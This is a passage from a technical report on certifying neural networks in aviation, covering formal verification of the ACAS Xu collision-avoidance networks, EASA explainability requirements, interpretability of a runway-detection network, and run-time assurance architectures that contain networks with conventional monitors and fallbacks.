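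The original tables took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced this to about 2 gigabytes by removing entries where the scores hardly varied, but that might still be too much for certified hardware on an unmanned aircraft. They therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft.

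Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every encounter had ended safely, the 3/p formula would only support a claim that the system fails in no more than about two encounters per million. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties for whole ranges of inputs. The table lists seven of these properties.

| Property | Result | Time for the completed checks |
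|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (lower is better) | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Proved for 42 networks each | 11 hours |
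| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network checked | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network checked | 11 hours |

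The researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable in the counterexamples where "clear of conflict" was the worst advisory. The property was too strict, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample after "weak left" was a real fault, because the network's output did not match the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown signs of this mismatch, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

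Solvers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a yearly contest that includes 186 ACAS Xu queries, each checking a single property on a single network. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of the proofs. In 2017, Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours for each of its 41 proofs of the first property.

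### From single advisories to whole encounters

Each of these properties concerns one advisory at one moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Checking the advisories and the motion together is called *closed-loop* verification.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from a near collision, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advisory that led to the near collision, and repeated this for each earlier second. If a path led back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, the system had failed to prevent the near collision despite having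 the whole encounter to do so.

Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of checks finite. Rounding can create collisions that the original system would avoid, so they used increasingly fine steps until they found cases where the original networks also failed. These failures occurred even though they had made the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They could prove the rounded version safe under stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

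Manzanas Lopez and colleagues asked a narrower question and got a more favourable result. They chose ten encounters in which two aircraft at the same height were on a collision course, and allowed for some uncertainty in the starting positions. Two tools proved that the aircraft would stay safely apart in all ten. The study covered 5 of the 45 networks and was not meant to cover every possible encounter. The ten proofs were valid, but Bak and Tran showed that the networks could still allow a collision.

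### A table that nobody wrote

The ACAS Xu table has features of both designed and learned components. A computer filled in its 600 million numbers, and nobody could read them all. But as in an engine map, each number has a meaning. It scores one advisory in one situation. A program can recalculate any entry from a model of how aircraft move, the penalties engineers chose and the entries for the situations that could come next. An engineer can also look up a situation and judge whether the advice makes sense. Katz and colleagues mention earlier work that analysed a related controller in table form to find situations in which collisions cannot occur.

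The networks that replaced the table cannot be checked this way, because no weight belongs to a particular situation. But the table still provides the right answer for every situation it lists, so a developer can quickly run the networks on all 120 million situations and compare the results, then use a solver to check the inputs in between. These checks would show that the networks match the table, but not that the table is safe. That depends on how well engineers described the aircraft and chose the costs.

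People can check these networks without having written them or being able to read them, because the networks have few inputs and an independent source defines what they should do. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, therefore suggests that networks with a small number of well-defined numerical inputs could be acceptable even at level A, if the developer completes the full learning assurance process and rules out unintended behaviour by proof or extremely dense testing. This goes further than EASA and the draft industry standard, which both stop at level C.

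Cofer, who works for Collins Aerospace, also describes how a solver checked a Boeing collision avoidance network. The solver confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance.

### Larger networks

EASA and Collins tested formal methods on a larger network in the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. The network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use in ground maintenance. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, all of which learning assurance requires. It also says that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models.

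Collins entered three versions of the network in the yearly competition. Some queries test whether the estimate stays nearly the same when a few sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Others test whether the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift steadily, or stays within an expected range. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17.

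The competition is growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and a year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets. These are some of the winner's results from 2026:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
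| Bearing life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Levy and Perl write that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, but these results show that this is no longer true in general. A solver's work depends less on the number of parameters than on how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the range of inputs it has to cover. If the range is small enough, most ReLUs stay either on or off throughout it, even in a very large network. The vision transformers are much smaller than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to analyse than ReLUs.

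Solvers also make mistakes, but DO-333 requires a sound method. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions did not guarantee soundness. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 1 incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The organisers eventually want every solver to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that a regulator would not have to trust the solver.

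### The missing specification for perception

In every query, a solver checks whether all inputs in one set produce outputs in another. For ACAS Xu, the inputs might be all the distances, angles and speeds at which an intruder is directly ahead. For a runway detector, the inputs would have to be all images that show a runway, and the outputs the correct positions of its corners, but nobody can write a formula that picks out those images.

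Developers therefore prove a property they can write down, called *local robustness*. They take one image that people have labelled and check whether the network's answer stays the same whenever each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Most checks of the image classifiers in the competition were for this property, one image at a time.

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied the same test to two Boeing networks. One predicts collisions during landing from eight numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the solver answered every query about it in less than a second. The other has about 100,000 neurons and sorts images of 255 by 255 pixels into people, vehicles and unfamiliar objects. The researchers chose 20 images it had classified correctly and gave the solver two hours for each.

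| Largest change to each pixel value | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is smaller than one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. A slight movement of the camera would change the pixels along an object's edge far more. The classifier also had an overall error rate of about 30%, even though the solver proved it robust to the smallest changes on all 20 images. Local robustness means only that an answer is stable near one image, so the proof does not show whether the network will be right about the next image.

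Kouvaros and colleagues call for richer specifications for perception, and mention recent work on changes in contrast and colour saturation. A more ambitious approach is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. One problem set in the competition joins a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera to a second network, which generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. The solver then covers four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and a property can refer directly to the aircraft's position. Nine tools settled all 60 queries in this set.

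These proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate. That network is itself trained on example images. If the examples include no wet taxiways, it may never generate one, and the proof would then not cover wet taxiways. The developer has to show that the generated images represent what the camera will see in service, which is the same problem that limits testing.

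## What regulators mean by explainability

Tests and proofs show what a network does, but EASA also asks for *explainability*, which it defines as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The definition concerns the information people receive, so a developer may be able to satisfy it with a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

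### Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots

EASA divides explainability by audience. *Development explainability* serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need technical detail. *Operational explainability* serves the people who work with the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. For example, if a landing system misplaces a runway, an engineer needs to find out what in the image caused the error, while the pilot needs to know within seconds not to rely on the guidance.

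Explainability is easy to confuse with three other properties:

| Property | What people can do if a system has it | How far a frozen neural network has it |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Follow each part of the program back to a requirement | Not for its weights |
| Predictability | Know in advance what the system will do | The same input always gives the same output, but nobody can foresee the output for a new image without running the network |
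| Mechanistic interpretability | Identify the computation inside the network that produces an output | In part; researchers can pick out some of the features it uses |

A system can have one of these without the others. A solver proved that many of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The proof makes their advice more predictable but does not explain it. A pilot who sees a message that the camera image is too dark knows why the guidance has stopped, but learns nothing about the network's weights.

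*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that traceability fails for neural networks because DO-178C assumes deterministic behaviour and trained networks are not deterministic. But a network is deterministic once its weights are frozen, and traceability is a different property from predictability. The paper's other reason, that no requirement specifies the weights, is sounder.

### What developers have to provide

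EASA has nine objectives for development explainability. The developer lists the people who need explanations (EXP-01) and what they need them for (EXP-02). At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that the network has no unintended behaviour.

The developer then chooses methods that meet these needs (EXP-03). EASA suggests several methods for image networks, drawn from its second project with Daedalean. Some describe the network as a whole, for example by finding the images that activate one of its units most strongly. Others explain a single output. A *saliency map*, or heat map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A *local approximation* is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. Rule extraction, a related technique, produces if-then rules that imitate a network.

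EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects research to produce better ones. It does not say how much of a network's behaviour these methods must explain, so an applicant has to agree on this with the agency.

The other six objectives require no insight into the network. The system must give a confidence level for each output (EXP-04). It must also check that its inputs, outputs and confidence levels stay within set limits (EXP-05 to EXP-07), and someone must be able to retrieve a record of its operation (EXP-08 and EXP-09). An airborne system needs memory that can survive a crash, for use in accident investigations.

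Such a record can help investigators explain an error. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, so they could run the recorded images through it again, alter them and see when the output changes. They might establish that fog caused the error without knowing which weights were involved.

### What pilots and controllers receive

How much operational explanation a system needs depends on how people work with it. A cockpit display that marks nearby aircraft needs no explanation beyond what existing design rules require, even if it contains a large vision network. A system that recommends a diversion airport needs more, because the pilot has to judge the recommendation. EASA suggests that the explanation include the goal, the factors the system weighed and the sources of its data. A fully autonomous system needs no operational explanation because it has no user.

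The developer must also decide how detailed each explanation should be (EXP-13) and when to give it (EXP-15). A system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, a long explanation could distract the crew and may have to wait.

EXP-17 requires each explanation to be valid. EASA suggests ways to make explanations clear, relevant, suitably detailed and timely, but offers no means of compliance for validity. This gap is serious because a clear, prompt but wrong explanation could persuade a pilot to accept a bad recommendation.

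The proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 seem to keep the same approach. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports that explanations must still take account of relevance, validity, detail and timing, and that users must know when they are dealing with AI.

### What EASA accepts when explanations fall short

EASA expects that developers will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. After planning the rest of the work, a developer must decide whether the remaining risk calls for extra protection (SRM-01) and, if so, provide it (SRM-02). The usual method is to monitor the network's output and switch to a conventional backup when something looks wrong. The developer may also let the user turn the network off.

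The decision depends on how fully the developer has met the objectives for explainability and learning assurance, on any in-service experience, and on the system's authority and criticality. Extra protection can make up for gaps only in explainability and learning assurance. A developer that cannot explain why its network sometimes misplaces a runway may add an independent check on the runway's position, but it must still work out how a misplaced runway would affect the aircraft. Adding the check also does not lift EASA's initial ban on learned components at levels A and B.

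Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper offers another substitute. It describes the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters. Developers cannot trace an output to a rule, so they show that the system produced it under the conditions they declared. This is much weaker evidence, because a landing system can misplace a runway in clear daylight, well inside its domain.

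### Whether the rules favour interpretable models

None of the aviation regimes requires an interpretable model, formally reduces the evidence required for one, or forbids opaque models as such. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that the assurance effort should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. The six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to demonstrate are all measurable properties of the network or its data, and none concerns whether people can interpret the network. The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, leaves out human factors, where EASA places operational explainability.

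EASA's limit at level C applies to machine learning in general. A small decision tree fitted to data would face the same limit as a vision network with millions of weights, although an engineer could read the whole tree in a minute.

Interpretability still helps indirectly. A developer who can explain more of a network has a better case for doing without a backup. Conventional software benefits much more. It can reach level A under DO-178C because people can produce the required evidence. EASA observes that some applicants are moving toward symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules, because of aviation's high safety standards.

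According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 3 gives symbolic AI a separate assurance process from machine learning. EASA does not treat symbolic AI as conventional software, because a reasoning engine reaches conclusions that nobody wrote down. For example, an engineer could read every rule in a system that chooses a diversion airport, but could not review every result if the choice depended on 30 yes-or-no facts, which can combine in about a billion ways.

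EASA proposes to lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. An opaque network could qualify, because the reduction depends on the safety benefit and not on whether anyone can explain the system.

### How a heat map can mislead

Suppose a simplified network decides whether an image shows a runway. It uses the visibility of the runway's edges, e, and the brightness of the approach lights in front of it, a:

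score = 0.1·e + 1 − max(0, 1 − a)

The network reports a runway if the score is above 0.5. In one image the edges are fully visible (e = 1) and the lights are bright (a = 3), so the score is 1.1.

A common type of heat map shows how much the score changes when each part of the image changes slightly. Dimming the lights from 3 to 2.9 has no effect, because the last term stays at zero. Fading the edges slightly, to e = 0.9, lowers the score to 1.09. The heat map therefore highlights the edges but not the lights, and a reviewer would probably conclude that the network relies on the runway.

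The network's score depends almost entirely on the runway lights. It falls to 0.1 when the lights are off, and the network misses a runway in plain view. When the lights are on but the runway edges are gone, the score is 1.0 and the network reports a runway that may not be there.

A method that added up the effect of brightening the lights from zero to full would have caught this, because it would attribute 1.0 of the 1.1 to the lights. But a certifier would then have two conflicting heat maps of the same network and would need some independent way to choose between them.

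One check is to remove a feature from the image and see whether the network's answer changes. This works well for the lights, but only if somebody suspects them, and the misleading heat map makes people less likely to. Another check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. If the heat map hardly changes, it is probably outlining edges in the photograph and shows little about what the network learned.

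*Explainable AI* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that saliency maps and similar tools can reveal whether a system relies on meaningful features or accidental correlations. It compares using them to inspecting a structure. This argument supports using such tools in certification, but the paper does not measure how often they are right. A heat map can show that a system relies on a bad cue, such as a watermark in the corner of an image, but it is far less useful for showing that the system relies on no bad cues.

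### Looking inside a runway network

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, by Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford (2026), is the most direct attempt to turn interpretability into evidence for EASA. They consider a full account of a deep network infeasible, and ask the narrower question of whether a network that locates runway corners relies on the runway itself or on the style of the image.

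Their network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so the researchers searched for patterns that recur across many patches. They found 512 such patterns, which they call atoms, and could closely reconstruct a patch's description from just eight. They also kept the network's last step simple to leave little room for hidden computation. It scores each patch and averages the patches' positions, giving more weight to higher scores.

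The training images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite image services. The researchers counted an atom as *content* if it appeared about equally often in images from all four sources, and as *style* if it appeared mainly in one or two. The content atoms they chose to display responded to runway markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon. The style atoms responded to things like rendering errors and background textures.

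The researchers then estimated how much the network relied on each atom and compared two versions of the network:

| Version | Reliance on content | Typical (median) error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other images | 82% | 1.9 pixels | 4.4 pixels |
| Trained from scratch | 80% | 3.2 pixels | 7.4 pixels |

The difference in reliance is no larger than the variation between training runs, but the second version's errors are about 70% larger. At several kilometres, an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. A certifier who looked only at the reliance figures could not tell which network was better, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not explain the gap in errors.

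The method has other weaknesses. The researchers split the atoms at the midpoint, so half of them count as content however good the network is. Any cue that is equally common in all four sources also counts as content. If approach lights were equally common in all of them, the dangerous network in the example above could score well.

The reliance figure is also an estimate based on the network's weights and on how often and how strongly each atom is active, rather than a measurement of what happens when atoms are switched off. An atom equally active in every patch would add to the total even though it would raise all the scores by the same amount and leave the predicted corners unchanged.

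Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that uses only 34 atoms and rejects an image if too few of the expected ones are active. Given one image with a runway and one without, it rates the first as more trustworthy 96% of the time. The images without a runway were crops that left out all four corners, so the test shows that the monitor detects a missing runway, but not whether it would detect that the network had misplaced the corners of a visible one.

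The researchers present this work as evidence about the network's "situation representation", which they say EASA's guidance requires developers to monitor. EASA uses the term mainly for systems that work in a team with people, so it may not expect this kind of evidence for a landing display. A certifier could still use the work alongside accuracy tests to support the choice of methods under EXP-03, but could not use it to replace those tests or rule out unintended behaviour.

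### Driving networks

Researchers are trying similar methods on networks that go directly from camera images to driving decisions. Developers often make such networks easier to understand by adding outputs or a written explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) points out that these additions do not identify the internal features the network uses to choose a path. For example, a car could brake because of a shadow but produce a plausible explanation that it braked for a pedestrian.

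This paper and *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) use *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that re-express the driving network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* examines whether the features match the car's motion and the camera images, and whether changing a feature changes how the network drives.

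Changing a feature is a stronger test than drawing a heat map. If strengthening a feature labelled "pedestrian ahead" makes the car brake, and suppressing it stops the braking, the feature contributes to the decision. But other features may also trigger braking, and the network may fail to respond to pedestrians in scenes that nobody tested.

The features also do not capture everything. In the runway network, the atoms accounted for a little over 90% of the variation in the patches that mattered most, and an unwanted behaviour could depend on the rest.

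## Containing a trained network with conventional software

If a developer cannot show that a network is safe enough by itself, the developer can instead limit what the network can do. In *run-time assurance*, a conventional program checks the network while the aircraft is operating, and a second conventional program takes over if the network fails the check. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced flight controllers, at least until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly.

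### How run-time assurance works

Suppose a network steers a delivery drone that must stay inside a permitted area. Several times a second, the software goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a heading and speed.
2. A monitor uses the drone's position and speed to work out whether the drone could still turn back before the edge of the area.
3. If it could, a switch passes the network's command to the autopilot.
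4. If the drone is getting too close, the switch passes on commands from a fallback program instead, which turns the drone around.
5. Once the drone is well inside the area again, the monitor can return control to the network.

The monitor, the switch and the fallback are designed components, so their developer can certify them under DO-178C. If they work and act in time, the drone stays inside the area however badly the network steers.

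In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 paper on control systems, which called it the *simplex architecture*. In 2001, Lui Sha described it in an aerospace setting as "using simplicity to control complexity". The fallback can be slower or less efficient than the network because it is rarely in control, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify.

The US Air Force already has a system like this on its F-16 fighters, with a human pilot in place of the network. The pilot flies freely until a crash into the ground is imminent. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. The system shows that the architecture works in service, but because it uses no machine learning, it doesn't show how well the architecture would contain a network.

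### What ASTM F3269 requires

The main standard for run-time assurance is F3269, first published in 2017 by the standards body ASTM International. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says it may also suit aircraft with people on board. ASTM calls the untrusted part a *complex function*, which can be a neural network, purchased software with no development records, or a pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

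Besides the monitor, switch and fallback, the standard requires an *input manager*, which checks data before the other designed parts use it. For example, it would mark an impossible compass reading, such as 400 degrees, as invalid.

The developer has to set an outer boundary that the aircraft must never cross and an inner one where the fallback takes over. The gap between them has to allow for every delay in detecting the problem, switching and recovering. Suppose a drone flies straight at the edge of its permitted area at 30 metres per second. In a turn with 30 degrees of bank, it gets about 160 metres closer before it is flying parallel to the edge. A one-second delay adds 30 metres and an allowance for position error adds 10, so the inner boundary has to be 200 metres inside the outer one. If the permitted area is a square with one-kilometre sides, the network can fly the drone only in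 the middle 600 by 600 metres, or 36% of the area. The standard allows the inner boundary to change during flight, so a drone flying parallel to the edge could go closer, but the monitor would then be harder to verify.

The developer also works out the system's *coverage*, the set of situations in which a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it. The aircraft may operate only in those situations. If the fallback cannot cope with strong gusts, the drone may not fly in them, even if the network handles them well.

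Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the assurance level of the function they protect, so all three need level A if the function does. The standard sets no minimum level for the network, but developers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed one. The standard is also meant to let developers improve the complex function after certification with little further approval. This would be a considerable advantage for networks, because each retrained version otherwise needs assurance again.

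### Splitting an assurance level between two parts

A monitor and fallback can also lower the level the network itself must meet. ARP4754, the SAE International guidelines that let the runway sign classifier's two networks stay at level D, contains the rules for this in aviation. ISO 26262 has a similar method for cars, called *ASIL decomposition*.

| Level of the whole function | Permitted levels for two independent parts |
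|---|---|
| Aviation level A | A and C, or B and B |
| Aviation level B | B and D, or C and C |
| ASIL D | D and no ASIL, C and A, or B and B |
| ASIL C | C and no ASIL, or B and A |

"No ASIL" means ordinary quality management is enough. A car maker could therefore pair a network that has no ASIL with a conventional monitor and fallback developed to ASIL D. In aviation, a network in a level A function would still have to meet level C, the highest level EASA plans to accept at first. The monitor and fallback would presumably have to be outside the machine learning constituent, because EASA does not let developers lower the level of items inside such a constituent.

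These splits are allowed only if the two parts are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both parts must meet the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Aviation has a similar check, *common cause analysis*, which looks for single events that could make several systems fail at once. *ARP4761A Introduction*, a guide by the consultancy AFuzion, warns that failure calculations often rely on independence that may not exist in practice.

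### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one such error in 10,000. If the misses have nothing to do with what caused the errors, the rate of undetected errors is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is the limit for a hazardous failure, and the developer has reached it with a network that would fall far short of it alone.

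Now suppose the monitor uses the same camera as the network, and 1% of the network's errors happen in fog that also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of those errors and one in 10,000 of the rest:

10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

The result is 100 times worse, even though the monitor still catches almost 99% of the errors. A very small shared weakness is enough to dominate the total:

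| Share of network errors that also defeat the monitor | Undetected errors per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Giving the monitor its own camera would protect against a dirty lens or a broken cable, but fog would still impair both cameras. Engineers traditionally search for shared causes of failure by looking for shared parts, such as a power supply or a processor. Fog is easy to overlook because it doesn't break any part. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes extending the search to limits of the technology, such as poor camera visibility in fog.

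Testing cannot easily establish independence either, as Butler and Finelli showed for pairs of programs. By the 3/p formula, developers here would need to observe about 30,000 network errors, all caught by the monitor, which would take 30 million hours. They can provoke errors faster in a simulator, but those errors may have different causes from errors in service.

A better argument for independence comes from the design. If a monitor calculates the aircraft's position from satellite signals and never uses the camera, fog cannot affect it. The developer can then verify the monitor as ordinary software and analyse separately what happens if the satellite signals fail.

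### What a monitor can and cannot check

Monitors work best when safety depends on something that conventional sensors measure. Airspeed and bank angle show whether an aircraft is within its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. Its position shows whether it has crossed a *geofence*, the boundary of a permitted area. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone project whose monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses its geofence, to keep it from flying on over a populated area. The monitor needs only the drone's position, so it can work without determining what the network should have done.

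A network that interprets images is much harder to check. To check whether an image shows a runway, a monitor needs a source of right answers, which software testers call an *oracle*, so it has to solve the same problem as the network. If engineers could write a conventional program that did this reliably, they wouldn't need the network. If they used a second network as the monitor, they would have to show that it was safe too.

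A monitor can still catch some perception errors by rejecting an image that is too dark, or a runway position that jumps 50 metres between frames. But it may miss the error when a network places the runway slightly wrong in image after image and none of the images is unusual. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) lists four things to monitor: the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs and the state of the aircraft. He also asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

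Conventional software can sometimes contain a trained network, because checking the network's output can require less precision than producing it. A network that steers an aircraft along a runway has to keep it close to the centreline, but a monitor only has to check that the aircraft will not run off the side, so it can tolerate an error of several metres.

### The taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace led a team from Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota that tested this with Boeing's experimental taxiing system. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work through its Assured Autonomy programme. Boeing's network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for the same task with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable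 parameters.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched a flight simulator for conditions that would make Boeing's network fail. In some, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the network on what they found removed several kinds of failure, but not all, so it still needed some protection.

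The Collins team added three conventional monitors that each estimated the distance from the centreline differently. One used GPS, another looked for the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third added up measured accelerations. The software used the GPS monitor unless GPS was missing or less accurate, in which case it switched to another. It could order the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team used formal specifications to generate the code that chose the monitor and the command, along with a proof that the code was correct.

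The team imitated defective networks by training one only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon, and training another only on afternoon images and running it at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these as individual runs and gives no rate of failures or needless stops, so the runs show that the mechanism works but not how reliably.

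The demonstration also depended on another source of position. If GPS fails in fog, the conventional vision monitor is likely to have trouble for the same reason as the network. The monitor based on accelerations would still work, but its errors build up, so the aircraft would eventually have to stop.

### The collision avoidance flights

In the programme's next phase, the network had to plan a route around another aircraft. Boeing trained the network by trial and error in about a million simulated encounters, then demonstrated it in 2021 on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, in Washington State (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, 2023).

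The network produces a route of 20 points, each 20 seconds apart, instead of moving the aircraft's controls directly. This lets conventional software check the next 400 seconds of flight before the aircraft follows the route. A conventional backup planner produces a second route. According to Cofer, the Collins software predicts where both aircraft will go, assesses whether each route keeps them far enough apart, and chooses one of the routes. The team's scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

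In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network alone avoided the other aircraft and returned to its original route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network needs a safety layer. But in most of the failures, the other aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. A monitor could not have helped in those cases, because no fallback could have avoided the conflict. In the ASTM standard's terms, these cases are outside the system's coverage.

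Cofer says in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that run-time assurance guaranteed there was no unintended behaviour in the flight demonstration. This guarantee depends on assumptions about how other traffic behaves. Boeing trained the network with a single intruder that held its course and whose exact position was known. In the flights, the network, and apparently the monitor too, got that position from the intruder's own radio broadcasts. If an aircraft broadcast the wrong position, or none, both would be wrong.

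### Safety nets

A developer who has a complete table of right answers can check a network more thoroughly. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified collision avoidance systems related to ACAS Xu, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. They run the trained networks on every situation in the original table and store each situation where the advice is wrong, together with the right answer. In flight, the software checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

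| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks give the right advice | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the table in every situation the table lists, however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation exactly, whereas statistical bounds are too loose to be useful.

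The guarantee does not cover situations that fall between the table's entries. The software rounds each real situation to the nearest one in the table, and the turning system lists only 41 directions to the other aircraft, about 9 degrees apart. Bak and Tran found that this kind of rounding can cause collisions that the original system would have avoided. For an earlier safety net, another team proved that the network agreed with the table across whole regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

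The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that the real ACAS X would need, but their simplified tables are far smaller than the real ones. A plain list of the best advice for each situation, at one byte per entry, would take about 2.1 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing or descending. It would give the same answers as the safety net in less space and without a network. The researchers estimate that more compact storage could reduce the larger system to 20 MiB, but storing two pieces of advice in each byte would reduce the larger list to about 17 MiB.

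A safety net may still save memory at full scale, where one part of ACAS Xu alone could have over a billion situations. Christensen and colleagues caution that the sizes they report cannot be used to predict whether it will. The method only works for problems with a complete table of correct answers, and nobody has such a table for images of runways.

### How much authority returns to designed code

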